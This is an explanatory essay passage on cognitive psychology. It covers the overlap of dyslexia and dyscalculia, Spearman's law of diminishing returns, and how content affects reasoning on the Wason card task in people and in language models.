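If the two disorders were unrelated, the share of children with both would be the product of the two prevalences. If each disorder affected 10 per cent of children, 100 in 10,000 would have both. If each affected 5 per cent, 25 in 10,000 would have both.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Joyner and Wagner found that students with a mathematics disability are twice as likely as other students to have a reading disability, according to *Inferencing Skill and Attentional Control*. Other research suggests a larger overlap. Singer and Strasser (2024), in *The Association Between Arithmetic and Reading Performance in School*, found an average correlation of 0.55 between arithmetic and reading across 68 samples with nearly 59,000 participants. If both skills follow the bell curve and each disorder is just the lowest part of one curve, we can use this correlation to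 predict how many children will have both disorders.

| Share of children with each disorder | Both, by chance (per 10,000) | Both, if one disorder doubles the risk of the other | Both, if the skills correlate at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 25 | about 48 | about 140 |
| 10 per cent | 100 | about 180 | about 360 |

A Spanish study, *Prevalence of risk for dyslexia, risk for dyscalculia, and their comorbidity*, screened 691 primary school pupils and found 59 at risk of dyslexia and 29 at risk of dyscalculia, including 14 at risk of both. If the two risks were independent, we would expect about 2.5 pupils (59 × 29/691) to have both, so the actual overlap was nearly six times as large. With the same cut-offs and a correlation of 0.55, we would expect about 12 pupils to be at risk of both, close to the actual 14.

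The ordinary correlation between reading and arithmetic, part of the positive manifold, may therefore be enough to explain the overlap in this study. With the same correlation, many children would still have only one disorder. If each disorder affects 10 per cent of children, about 64 per cent of those with dyslexia would not have dyscalculia.

Joyner and Wagner's figure implies a weaker link than this calculation does. Some of the difference probably comes from the cut-offs researchers use and how they recruit children, since published estimates of the overlap range from 11 to 70 per cent.

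### Generalist genes and multiple deficits

The behavioural geneticists Yulia Kovas and Robert Plomin argued in the mid-2000s that most genes that affect one learning disability also affect others, and they called these generalist genes. The evidence comes from comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's reading predicts the other's arithmetic better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, some of the same genes probably influence both skills.

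Researchers summarise such data as a genetic correlation, which is 1 if exactly the same genetic influences affect both traits and 0 if the influences are unrelated. *Insights into Dyslexia Genetics Research from the Last Two Decades* cites a meta-analysis of 38 twin studies, in which the average genetic correlation was 0.71 between dyslexia and dyscalculia and 0.42 between dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so roughly half of the genetic variation in one learning disorder is shared with the other, and the genes are only partly "generalist".

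Shared genes also don't have to act on a shared mental process. A gene that directly impaired only reading could still lower a child's mathematics score, because children need to read textbooks and word problems. The panel that Carroll and colleagues consulted agreed that dyslexia can affect how people learn mathematics. Mutualism, the theory that abilities boost one another during childhood, would also predict a genetic correlation, even between skills that start out separate.

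In 2006 the psychologist Bruce Pennington proposed the multiple-deficit model, in which a disorder results from several risk factors that add up or interact, and no single factor has to be present in every case. This allows dyslexia and dyscalculia to have both separate and shared causes. Trouble with the sounds of words mainly raises the risk of dyslexia, and trouble with quantities mainly raises the risk of dyscalculia, while slow processing or poor working memory raises both. This fits what Viesel-Nordmeyer and colleagues found. The learning process may also be a shared factor. *Comorbid Word Reading and Mathematics Computation Difficulty at Start of First Grade* (Fuchs and Fuchs, 2024) describes how number facts accumulate in long-term memory in a process that parallels learning to read words. A child who forms such memories slowly might fall behind in both subjects.

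The model is plausible but flexible enough to fit almost any result after the fact. Researchers can test it only if they say beforehand which factors the disorders share and how much each one contributes.

### Brain scans and diagnoses

If each disorder came from one faulty part of the brain, scans of children with the same diagnosis should show similar differences. Roma Siugzdaite and colleagues, in *Transdiagnostic Brain Mapping in Developmental Disorders* (2020), looked for this pattern in 479 children and teenagers, 337 of whom had been struggling with learning. A machine learning program sorted them by their cognitive test results and then, separately, by the structure of the outer layer of their brains. The two groupings were related but did not match one to one, and children with the same kind of brain structure could have quite different difficulties.

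The researchers then mapped each child's brain as a network of connections and simulated damage to it. Some networks depended heavily on hubs, which are regions with many connections. Children with these networks had either no cognitive impairments or only selective ones. Children whose networks relied less on hubs had the most severe and widespread impairments. Whether a local weakness affects one ability or many may therefore depend on how the rest of the brain is organised.

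According to a University of Cambridge press release, differences between the children's brains did not correspond to their diagnoses or predict specific cognitive difficulties. The second claim is stronger than the paper's finding, which was that brain differences and cognitive difficulties did not match one to one. The release's examples are autism and ADHD, not dyslexia and dyscalculia. Brain structure is also a coarse measure, so failing to find a region for each disorder does not prove that none exists. Morsanyi and colleagues report that the brain differences linked to dyslexia are strikingly consistent across languages, and that some are visible in children with a family history of dyslexia before they have had reading lessons.

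The evidence from brain activity is also mixed. *Dyscalculia and dyslexia*, an imaging study with almost the same title as Landerl's, found that children with the two disorders had similar patterns of activity during arithmetic. However, it did not include tasks that depend more directly on sounds or quantities, which might have revealed a difference.

### Williams syndrome in infants and adults

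The developmental psychologists Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Michael Thomas raised a more basic objection to treating such disorders as missing modules. An adult with a brain injury had a complete set of skills before losing one, whereas a child with a genetic disorder has developed every ability in a brain that was unusual from the start.

McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, lists the assumptions that researchers need in order to infer the structure of the normal mind from brain damage. Healthy minds must have the same basic structure, their parts must be able to fail separately, and the undamaged parts must keep working much as before, without forming new structures to compensate. The last assumption is doubtful for adults such as D.F., whose brain may have reorganised after her injury, and much more doubtful for children, whose brains are still developing.

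Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith called this assumption "residual normality" and tested it in 2002 with artificial neural networks. The same kind of damage could have very different effects depending on whether they inflicted it before or after training. When they damaged a network before training, its other parts often changed to compensate as it learned. A selective deficit in a trained network therefore did not show what would happen if the same part were faulty from the start.

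Their main human example was Williams syndrome, a rare condition in which one copy of chromosome 7 lacks about 25 genes. Adults with the syndrome often speak fluently but have great difficulty with numbers and with tasks such as copying a pattern of blocks. Some researchers had taken this as a sign of an intact language module beside a damaged number module. (As Bates pointed out, the language of most older children with the syndrome is close to their mental age rather than normal.)

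In 1999 Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and their colleagues compared people with Williams syndrome to people with Down syndrome at different ages. Adults with Williams syndrome had better vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome but were worse at judging numbers. Among infants and toddlers, the two groups were equally delayed in understanding words. The young children with Williams syndrome noticed a change between two and three objects, as typical infants do, while those with Down syndrome did not. The adult profile therefore could not have been present from birth.

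This is a strong argument against inferring an infant's abilities from an adult's test results, but later evidence weakened the part about number. In 2008 Jo Van Herwegen, Karmiloff-Smith and others found that young children with Williams syndrome could tell two items from three when the total area of the items also changed, but could not tell eight from sixteen when the researchers controlled for area, which typical infants can do at six months. The early success of infants with Williams syndrome may have come from keeping track of a few objects, and they may already have had difficulty with larger numbers. This problem doesn't affect the results for language.

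There are similar doubts about face recognition. People with Williams syndrome do nearly as well as others on some standard face recognition tests, and Karmiloff-Smith thought they did so in an unusual way, by relying more on single features than on the whole face. Helen Tager-Flusberg and colleagues disputed this in 2003, after finding that people with the syndrome recognised whole faces much as other people do. Whichever side is right, a normal score alone does not show that a child has developed the normal process.

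### The defence of selective deficits

Defenders of the older approach reply that questioning its assumptions is not enough. McGeer quotes the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza, who argued that every science interprets its data in the light of theories, and that critics should show where the method has held back progress. Some people also have a developmental disorder that seems very selective, including some with developmental face blindness, who have never been able to recognise faces normally despite having no known brain injury.

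One of them, a man in his fifties called Edward, took part in several experiments by Bradley Duchaine and colleagues. In a 2004 experiment, he learned to tell apart greebles, invented objects that differ in small details, as well as other people did. This counts against a popular explanation that faces are hard only because recognising them takes expertise with objects that look very much alike. In 2006 the team tested the other proposed explanations, such as a general problem in seeing how the parts of an object fit together, and rejected them all. Edward's case would be hard to explain if an early fault always spread to related abilities.

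He may not be typical, though. Joshua Geskin and Marlene Behrmann reviewed the published cases of face blindness without brain injury in 2018 and found 238 with good enough data to compare face and object recognition. About 80 per cent of these people also had trouble recognising objects. Some of the other 20 per cent might have shown a problem on harder object tests. But unless all of them would have, face blindness can develop without trouble recognising objects, as can also happen after brain injury, although the two problems usually develop together.

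According to a Lancaster University entry on double dissociation, striking dissociations are rare in children and hard to interpret because impairments change with age. The entry cites the psychologist Dorothy Bishop's view that researchers should study how impairments become associated in groups of children, instead of looking for single cases in which they separate. Both kinds of study are useful, because Edward's case could show whether a separation is possible but not how often it happens, which requires a large group.

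### Skills that separate only after learning

Understanding dyslexia and dyscalculia also requires both kinds of evidence. The children Landerl studied show that reading and number skills can fail separately during development, while the twin studies suggest that the two disorders share many causes. Both can be true because two skills can share half their genetic influences and still depend partly on different processes.

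This limits what we can conclude from brain injuries. S.A., S.O. and P.R. could still subtract after losing almost all their grammar, but they had learned arithmetic decades earlier and may have needed language to learn it. Snowling, Moll and Hulme (2021), in *Language difficulties are a shared risk factor*, found that early language difficulties and a family history of dyslexia are associated with both reading and mathematics disorders, which fits that possibility. An injury in adulthood can show which skills work independently once learned, but not whether the person could have learned one without the other.

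## Do abilities separate at high intelligence? Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Children with dyslexia or dyscalculia are unusually weak in one skill. Very able people might also have uneven abilities. Spearman proposed in the 1920s that the general factor accounts for less of the difference between people as ability rises, which psychologists now call Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If he was right, people of low general ability tend to do about equally badly on everything, and people with higher general ability tend to have more uneven skills.

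### Engines and coal

In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) compared two groups of children who took similar sets of twelve tests, ranging from naming opposites to strength of grip. The average correlation between tests was 0.47 among 78 normal children and 0.78 among 22 children he called "defective". Both figures are rough because he corrected them for measurement error, which raised several of the second group's correlations to 1.0.

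Spearman compared specific abilities to engines that run on the mental energy of g. A ship that makes 15 knots on a moderate amount of coal can gain another five by burning more, but doubling the extra coal will not double the extra speed. He also compared g to money a farmer invests in land, where each additional sum brings a smaller return. By this reasoning, people with high g differ mainly in their specific abilities.

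Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived the idea in 1989 with data from the Wechsler scales, the most widely used intelligence tests. They divided the tests' reference samples into five groups by ability. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) reports that the average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 in the lowest group, with IQs below 78, to about 0.4 in the highest, with IQs above 122. Detterman and Daniel suggested that a weak central process limits everything that depends on it. Process overlap theory similarly proposes that weak attention limits performance on every kind of test, but that attention matters less once it is reliable.

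Abilities are still related at the top, since a correlation of 0.4 is well above zero, but the law affects how surprising an uneven profile is. If scores are equally spread out in both groups, about one person in 100 will have a gap of at least two standard deviations between two tests that correlate at 0.7, compared with one in 15 if they correlate at 0.4. Savants such as L.E. have very large gaps despite low general ability, but the law describes averages, so it allows for such exceptions.

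### How selection lowers a correlation

Spearman also compared schoolchildren with university students and found lower correlations among the students. Completion tests, for example, correlated with g at 0.88 in the schoolchildren and 0.53 in the students. But he noticed that the university had already turned away weaker applicants, which lowers correlations by itself.

Suppose verbal and mathematical scores correlate at 0.6 in the population and follow the bell curve, and a college admits people by the total of the two. An applicant with a weak verbal score can get in only with a strong mathematical score, and vice versa. This selection reduces the spread of the totals but leaves the spread of the differences between the two scores unchanged. The correlation among the students is then

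$$r' = \frac{V(1+r)-(1-r)}{V(1+r)+(1-r)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation in the population and $V$ is the variance of the students' totals as a fraction of the variance in the population. If the college admits the top half, $V$ is 0.36 and the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.18. If it admits only the top tenth, $V$ is 0.17 and the correlation becomes −0.19. The students now look like specialists, although the two abilities are related in the same way at every level of the population.

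In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (2021), Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues produced the same effect in a simulation of 17,000 people taking four tests. When they removed the 28 per cent with the highest general scores, the average correlation between tests of different kinds fell from about 0.57 to 0.33.

Selection lowers correlations whichever end of the range it removes, as that simulation shows. In the college example, the rejected half of the population would also have a correlation of 0.18. Selection is therefore most misleading when researchers compare a selected group with an unselected one, such as students with schoolchildren. Selection does not easily explain Detterman and Daniel's result, because the cut-offs for their lowest and highest groups were equally far from the average IQ of 100. If scores follow the bell curve, selection should have lowered both correlations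 by the same amount.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

However, scores often do not follow the bell curve. Many able people get full marks on an easy test, so their scores do not show how they differ, and the test's correlations with other tests fall at the top of the range. This ceiling effect can produce the pattern the law predicts even if the law is false. On a very hard test, many weaker people score close to zero, which lowers correlations at the bottom and can hide the pattern.

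A less obvious distortion is skew, where one tail of the distribution of scores is longer than the other. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, simulated tests with skewed scores. They then divided people into groups and compared the correlations, the traditional method that had produced most of the evidence for the law. Skew in one direction imitated the law, and skew in the other imitated its reverse, even at levels that researchers usually consider harmless. Murray and colleagues therefore questioned whether the law had real support.

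Researchers sometimes correct for skew by rescaling the scores to fit the bell curve, but this can make the problem worse. When Korneev and colleagues rescaled their simulated sample without its top scorers, the result closely resembled the pattern the law predicts, although they had built no such effect into the data.

Conditions on the day of the test can also create a false effect. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose scores suffered to different degrees from problems such as illness, low motivation or trouble with the language. A child with a fever will probably do badly on every test and so end up among the low scorers, where such uniformly poor results raise the correlations between tests.

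### Letting the general factor's influence vary

Tucker-Drob avoided dividing people into groups. He analysed the scores of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101 on seven broad abilities, including knowledge, reasoning and short-term memory. Instead of assuming that each ability rises with g in a straight line, he allowed the line to bend. Without its terms for age, his model is

$$y = \nu + \lambda_1 g + \lambda_2 g^2 + u$$

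where $y$ is a person's score on one ability, $\nu$ a constant, $g$ their level on the general factor in standard deviations from the average, and $u$ the part specific to that ability. At any level of $g$, the slope of the line is $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 g$. If $\lambda_2$ is negative, the line flattens as $g$ rises, as the law predicts.

Among adults who were not students, $\lambda_1$ for knowledge was 25.4 and $\lambda_2$ was −7.8. The slope therefore fell from about 41 points per standard deviation of g for people one standard deviation below average to about 10 for people one standard deviation above it. For short-term memory, the slope fell much less, from about 22 to 15.

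Tucker-Drob fitted the model separately to schoolchildren, students and other adults. All 21 estimates of $\lambda_2$ were negative, though only 11 were statistically significant. The share of variance that g accounted for was roughly 20 to 45 percentage points lower at the 93rd percentile of ability than at the 7th.

Ceiling and floor effects probably do not explain this. Tucker-Drob found no sign of either in the scores, and he got similar results when he kept only people within one standard deviation of the average. He also used a scale on which a given number of points should mean the same thing at every level. For example, a person whose score is 10 points above an item's difficulty has a 75 per cent chance of solving it, whether the item is easy or hard.

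But the result depends on accepting that scale, because stretching the upper end of the knowledge scale would straighten the line. Korneev and colleagues applied a related scale to test results from more than 11,000 military school recruits. The correlations weakened as ability rose, but the variation specific to each test also shrank, and it should grow if the law is right. They doubt that traditional test scores can distinguish the law from other effects that look like it.

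Local structural equation modelling is another way to avoid dividing people into arbitrary groups. Researchers choose a point on a scale such as age, fit a factor model that gives most weight to people near that point, then move along the scale and repeat. This lets them track a relationship without assuming that it follows a particular curve. Hartung, Doebler and colleagues (2018) used this method on a later edition of Tucker-Drob's test battery in *Dedifferentiation and differentiation of intelligence in adults across age*. The link between reasoning and knowledge did not change significantly with age or years of education. This is only weak evidence against the law, because years of education are a rough guide to ability.

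### A century of studies

Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a hundred years. On average, tests correlated less with each other and loaded less on g as ability rose, and the effect hardly changed in size over the century. Korneev and colleagues point out that only a little more than half of the studies directly confirmed the law. Combining many studies does not remove an artefact they share, and most of the older ones compared groups in the way Murray and colleagues criticised.

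Moritz Breit and his colleagues therefore included only methodologically sound research in their systematic review, *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), which covered 51 studies with 264,300 participants. Most of the results supported the law in both children and adults, and the effects were large enough to matter in practice. In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), Breit, Brunner and colleagues also found support for the law at all ages in 4,129 people who had taken German versions of the Wechsler tests, with particularly large effects in young adults.

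Estimates of the size of the effect vary widely. Tucker-Drob describes several studies that compared how much of the variance a single factor explained in people of lower and higher ability. The difference was about 2 percentage points among 3,430 Spanish university applicants and about 12 among 823 Spanish adults. In 6,359 Americans aged 2 to 95, the factor explained 52 per cent of the variance in the lower group and 29 per cent in the higher group. The difference may have been small among the applicants because few people of low ability apply to university.

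Some studies have found little or no evidence for the law. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at seven, nine and ten. The main factor explained more variance in the lower-scoring half at every age, but the difference was mostly too small to be significant.

The law probably holds on average, since it also appears in studies designed to avoid the known artefacts. Its strength is still uncertain.

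### Ability or age

A related idea is that abilities become less correlated as children grow up and more correlated again in old age. Henry Garrett proposed the first half in 1938, and Benjamin Balinsky added the second in 1941. Gustav Lienert and Helmut Crott noted in 1964 that the law of diminishing returns alone could produce both changes, because most mental abilities rise during childhood and decline late in life.

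Telling the two explanations apart requires a model that includes both age and ability. When Tucker-Drob fitted one, the effect of ability remained, while age had little effect. A few abilities became more closely tied to g during childhood and less so in adulthood, the opposite of what Garrett and Balinsky had predicted. Breit's 2022 review also found no support for separation during childhood, but it found that abilities become more closely related in old age.

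*Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* followed a group of Scots born in 1936. Between the ages of 70 and 82, their abilities became more closely related, at a rate that closely matched the decline in their average performance. This fits Lienert and Crott's suggestion that falling ability explains the change, but a disease process that damages many abilities at once would produce the same pattern.

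### Mathematical and verbal tilt

Uneven abilities among very able teenagers can predict what they do as adults. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed gifted young Americans since the 1970s. *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* (Park, 2007) examined the careers of 2,409 people in the top 1 per cent of ability who had taken the SAT, a university admission test, by the age of 13. An ordinary school test would have been too easy to show many of the differences between them.

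Park measured each person's level by adding their mathematical and verbal scores, and their tilt by subtracting the verbal score from the mathematical one. A teenager with 600 in mathematics and 500 in verbal has the same level as one with the reverse scores, but their tilts are +100 and −100. Over more than 25 years, level helped to predict how much creative success people had, while tilt helped to predict whether they had it in literature or in science and technology. A teenager who already loves mathematics probably practises it more, so tilt may partly measure interest.

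The prediction is good evidence that the tilts were more than measurement error. It does not confirm the law of diminishing returns, because tilt would be common in such a group even if abilities were equally correlated at every level. For example, if verbal and mathematical ability correlate at 0.6, people in the top 1 per cent for verbal ability will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in verbal ability but only about 1.6 in mathematics.

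### Why so few people are exceptional at everything

Imperfect correlation also makes all-round excellence rare. Gignac (2025), in *The number of exceptional people*, estimated how many people are at least two standard deviations above average in intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability. He chose these three traits because they predict success at work and in education. Earlier research suggested that intelligence is almost unrelated to the other two (correlations of −0.03 and 0.07), which correlate with each other at 0.42.

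Gignac simulated 20 million people with these correlations. About 16 per cent were at least average on all three traits, and just under 1 per cent were at least one standard deviation above average on all three. Only 85 in a million were at least two standard deviations above average on every trait, and only one person of the 20 million was at least three standard deviations above.

Two of these traits concern personality, so the figures do not apply directly to mental abilities. The same calculation for three abilities that correlate at 0.5 with each other gives a much higher but still small number.

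| Correlations between the three traits | People per million at least two standard deviations above average on all three |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| As in Gignac's simulation | 85 |
| 0.5 between each pair | about 1,400 |
| Perfect | about 23,000 |

Gignac's simulation used only bell curves and correlations that stay the same as ability rises, so none of these figures depends on the law of diminishing returns. If correlations between abilities are in fact weaker at the top, fewer than 1,400 people in a million would excel at all three.

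Weak correlations also make it more likely that a given person is exceptional at something. Spearman believed that many narrow abilities depend very little on g and vary almost independently. He concluded that every normal person is "a genius at something, as well as an idiot at something". With 100 completely independent abilities, nine people in ten would be at least two standard deviations above average on one or more of them. Real abilities are positively correlated, so the true proportion would be lower. Spearman admitted that no test of his time could identify a particular person's gift.

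## The card selection task: one logical form, different success rates

Healthy people can solve one problem and fail another that has the same logical form. The best-known example is the selection task, which the British psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards on a table show A, D, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

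The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The D is irrelevant because the rule concerns only vowels, and the 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Most people choose A and 4, or only A, according to *Reasoning in the Wason 4-Card Selection Task*, a University of Sussex class handout. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of people choose correctly. In a 2004 study, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got such a problem right less than half the time.

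In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers looking for under-age drinkers. In one version, the cards show beer, Coke, 19 and 17, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 18. The officer has to check the beer drinker's age and the 17-year-old's drink, so the correct cards are beer and 17, which correspond to A and 7. About 75 per cent of the students chose correctly, according to the science magazine Nautilus.

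According to the Sussex handout, people generally do no better on the abstract cards after solving an easier, familiar version, and most do not notice that the two problems have the same form.

### Permission rules and cheaters

Psychologists first thought that realistic content made the task easier. In 1972 Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues found that British participants did well with a rule about the postage on sealed envelopes. But Griggs and Cox could not reproduce this result with Americans, according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*. Another possible explanation is that people succeed only if the content reminds them of cases in which someone broke the rule. In another study, nearly 70 per cent of participants correctly checked whether a store manager had approved large purchases. InThinking, a study-guide site, counts that study as support for the memory explanation,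 but memory does not explain the result, because few of the participants can have managed a department store.

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people have general rules for reasoning about permission, such as "if the precondition is not satisfied, the action must not be taken". They gave the postage problem to students in Hong Kong, where a similar rule had existed, and in Michigan, where it had not. The Hong Kong students did better at first, but the Michigan students caught up when the researchers explained the rule's purpose. Cheng and Holyoak also tested an abstract permission rule, that one must satisfy precondition P before taking action A. About 61 per cent of participants solved this version, compared with 19 per cent for a version about cards.

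Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 for a narrower ability, to spot cheaters who take a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Exchanging favours benefits people only if they can do this, so she thought natural selection had given humans a mental procedure for it. In one of her stories, a man who eats cassava root, a prized aphrodisiac, must have a tattoo, which only married men have. About three quarters of participants solved this problem, but only about a fifth did when the rule in the story just described local habits.

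Cosmides then reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Logically, participants should now check the men with tattoos and the men who are not eating cassava. But a cheater is still a man who eats cassava without a tattoo, and about two thirds of participants checked for cheaters. Since they did so even when logic required different cards, their success with the original rule probably did not come from logic either.

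But this experiment does not distinguish between the two theories. Cheng and Holyoak replied that people read the reversed rule as permission (a man with a tattoo *may* eat cassava), so the violation stays the same. A better test is a safety rule, such as having to wear rubber gloves to clear up spilt blood. Ken Manktelow and David Over found that people reason well about such rules, although someone who breaks one is not cheating anybody. Cosmides and her colleagues responded by proposing a second procedure, for hazards.

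They had some evidence from brain injury. In 2002 Valerie Stone, Cosmides and others described R.M., a man with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion and social judgement. He solved 70 per cent of problems about safety rules but only 39 per cent of those about social exchange, while healthy people did about equally well on both. A difference in difficulty seems unlikely to explain his uneven scores, but this is still a single dissociation.

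### Relevance and useful evidence

Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed in 1995 that most people choose the cards that the rule makes seem relevant, rather than working out which cards could break it. A rule about drinking makes people think of under-age drinkers, but a rule about vowels and even numbers makes them think of vowels and even numbers.

To test this, the researchers described a machine that prints a 4 or a 6 on the front of each card and an E or an A on the back. A fault had made it print some 6s with an A. The manager repaired it and declared that if a card has a 6 on the front, it now has an E on the back. More than half the participants correctly chose the 6 and the A. The story involves no permission and no cheating, so people can succeed without either. The theory's weakness is that it is hard to measure in advance how relevant a card will seem.

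Adding "not" to the rule can lead people to the right answer by accident. If the rule is that a card with a vowel does *not* have an even number, the correct cards are A and 4, the ones most people choose anyway. People tend to choose the cards a rule mentions, whether or not the rule contains "not", a tendency the psychologist Jonathan Evans called matching bias. He and Wason found in 1975 that people give reasons that fit whichever cards they chose, so their explanations are as unreliable as H.M.'s account of how he sorted cards.

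Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual choice may be a sensible way to gather evidence. Suppose you want to know whether a certain mushroom always makes people ill. You would ask those who ate it how they feel, and you might ask ill people what they ate. You would hardly question every healthy person in town, although a healthy person who had eaten the mushroom would refute the rule. Oaksford and Chater measured the value of a check by how much uncertainty it should remove:

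$$\text{gain}=H(\text{before})-\sum_k P(k)\,H(\text{after }k)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, which is 1 when the rule is as likely to be true as false and 0 when you are sure. $P(k)$ is the probability that the check gives result $k$. Suppose one person in ten has eaten the mushroom, and one in ten of the others is ill. If the rule is false, those who ate it are ill no more often than anyone else. If you start from even odds, checking someone who ate the mushroom should remove 0.76 bits of uncertainty, checking an ill person 0.16, checking a healthy person 0.05 and checking someone who did not eat it none. People prefer the corresponding cards in the same order.

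If half the people had eaten the mushroom and half of the others were ill, checking a healthy person would provide 0.31 bits of information, and checking an ill one only 0.02. People should therefore choose the equivalent of the 7 more often when the things in the rule are common. Oaksford and Chater's group found signs of this, but Klaus Oberauer and his colleagues did not in 1999. Wason's instructions also concern only four cards, not a sample from a large population, and for those four only A and 7 matter.

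No single theory explains all these results. Together, they show that people can choose the right cards without applying a general rule of logic.

### When the conclusion is believable

Beliefs also affect how people judge syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Take the argument that all birds lay eggs and sparrows lay eggs, so sparrows are birds. It may seem fine, but the same form would prove that crocodiles are birds. An argument is valid only if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people in 1983 to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. Averaged over three experiments, the percentages of arguments that participants accepted were:

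| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89 | 56 |
| Invalid argument | 71 | 10 |

On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability raised it by 47. Validity had a larger effect when people disbelieved the conclusion. Chad Dube and his colleagues argued in 2010 that a believable conclusion mainly makes people more willing to answer "valid" and hardly changes how well they can tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

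### Competence, performance and irrationality

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates the difference with babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity. But they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect objects to fall and just have poor control of their hands.

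The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used the distinction in 1981 to argue that experiments like Wason's could never show that people are irrational. He said that our standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions, so people's basic competence cannot conflict with those standards. He concluded that wrong answers must come from slips, lack of special training or a misleading test.

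Keith Stanovich and Richard West replied in 2000 with evidence from individual differences. Students who solved the abstract card task tended to score higher on university admission tests, as did students who resisted belief bias. The difference in admission scores was much smaller for the drinking-age version. If wrong answers were random slips, they should not be related to test scores, so many errors seem to reflect real limits on people's reasoning. This doesn't fully answer Cohen, because higher-scoring students may also be better at guessing what the experimenter means.

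Firestone wants researchers to consider such limits whenever they compare people with machines, and suggests three ways to make the comparison fair. The first is to give machines human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of such programs, the changes needed to make them label a cat as a dog also made the picture look more like a dog to people. The second is to give people the machine's limits. A program that labels a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle" may have only a fixed list of labels, and people who must choose from such a list agree with it more often than chance would predict. The third is to adapt the task to each, much as psychologists reward children with stickers and adults with money.

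Some differences remain even in a fair comparison. Firestone's example is a type of image-recognition network that could not learn to tell whether two shapes were the same.

Researchers also need real human scores to compare with a model's. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticises judging machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Anyone who didn't know that most people choose A and 4 would think a model that did the same was unable to reason.

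### Comparing people and early language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written problems to language models and, in a later version of the study, to 985 people in Britain. The easiest task was to complete a comparison such as "if puddles are bigger than seas, then…". The others were syllogisms and the card task, with realistic, arbitrary or nonsense rules. The models were Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, so the models could not write out their reasoning first.

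People and models did well on the comparisons regardless of content. On syllogisms, all of them did better when logic and belief agreed. On the card task, realistic rules helped people and three of the five models, with weaker evidence for the other two. The syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, even among problems of the same kind.

In the card task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six, and people overall did not do significantly better than that. A bonus for correct answers made no significant difference. Only the slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only with realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people. They made fewer matching errors but more often chose the equivalent of the D. Some of these differences may come from the format, since people clicked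 on cards one at a time while models had to give both in a single answer.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the models' content effects. The models may have copied human mistakes from their training texts, or they may have learned that what people write is mostly believable, which makes a believable answer a good guess.

### Content effects in reasoning models

Abe and colleagues tested nine open models, including four reasoning models from 2025. Half of the 160 card problems used rules about what someone must or must not do, such as a nurse having to wear gloves. The other half used arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. The table shows the percentage of problems that each reasoning model solved without examples.

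| Model | "Must" and "must not" rules | Arbitrary rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |

All four did far better on arbitrary rules than most people do, but the effect of content was still large. The rules about duties also made more sense than the others, so the study cannot separate the effect of "must" from that of meaningful content.

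The two larger models also made a different mistake from most people. With arbitrary rules, they chose the equivalents of A and 7 at least 90 per cent of the time but often added a card they did not need. They may have treated "if" as "if and only if", which would make all four cards worth checking. Abe and colleagues conclude that the models' errors generally fit matching bias but note that these extra cards are an exception.

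A model can be nearly free of content effects on one task and still show them on another. On syllogisms, the best models of 2025 showed almost no belief bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) compared accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree with accuracy on arguments where they conflict. The gap was 0.9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 for gpt-oss-20b, but gpt-oss-20b had a gap of 27.5 points between the two kinds of card problem.

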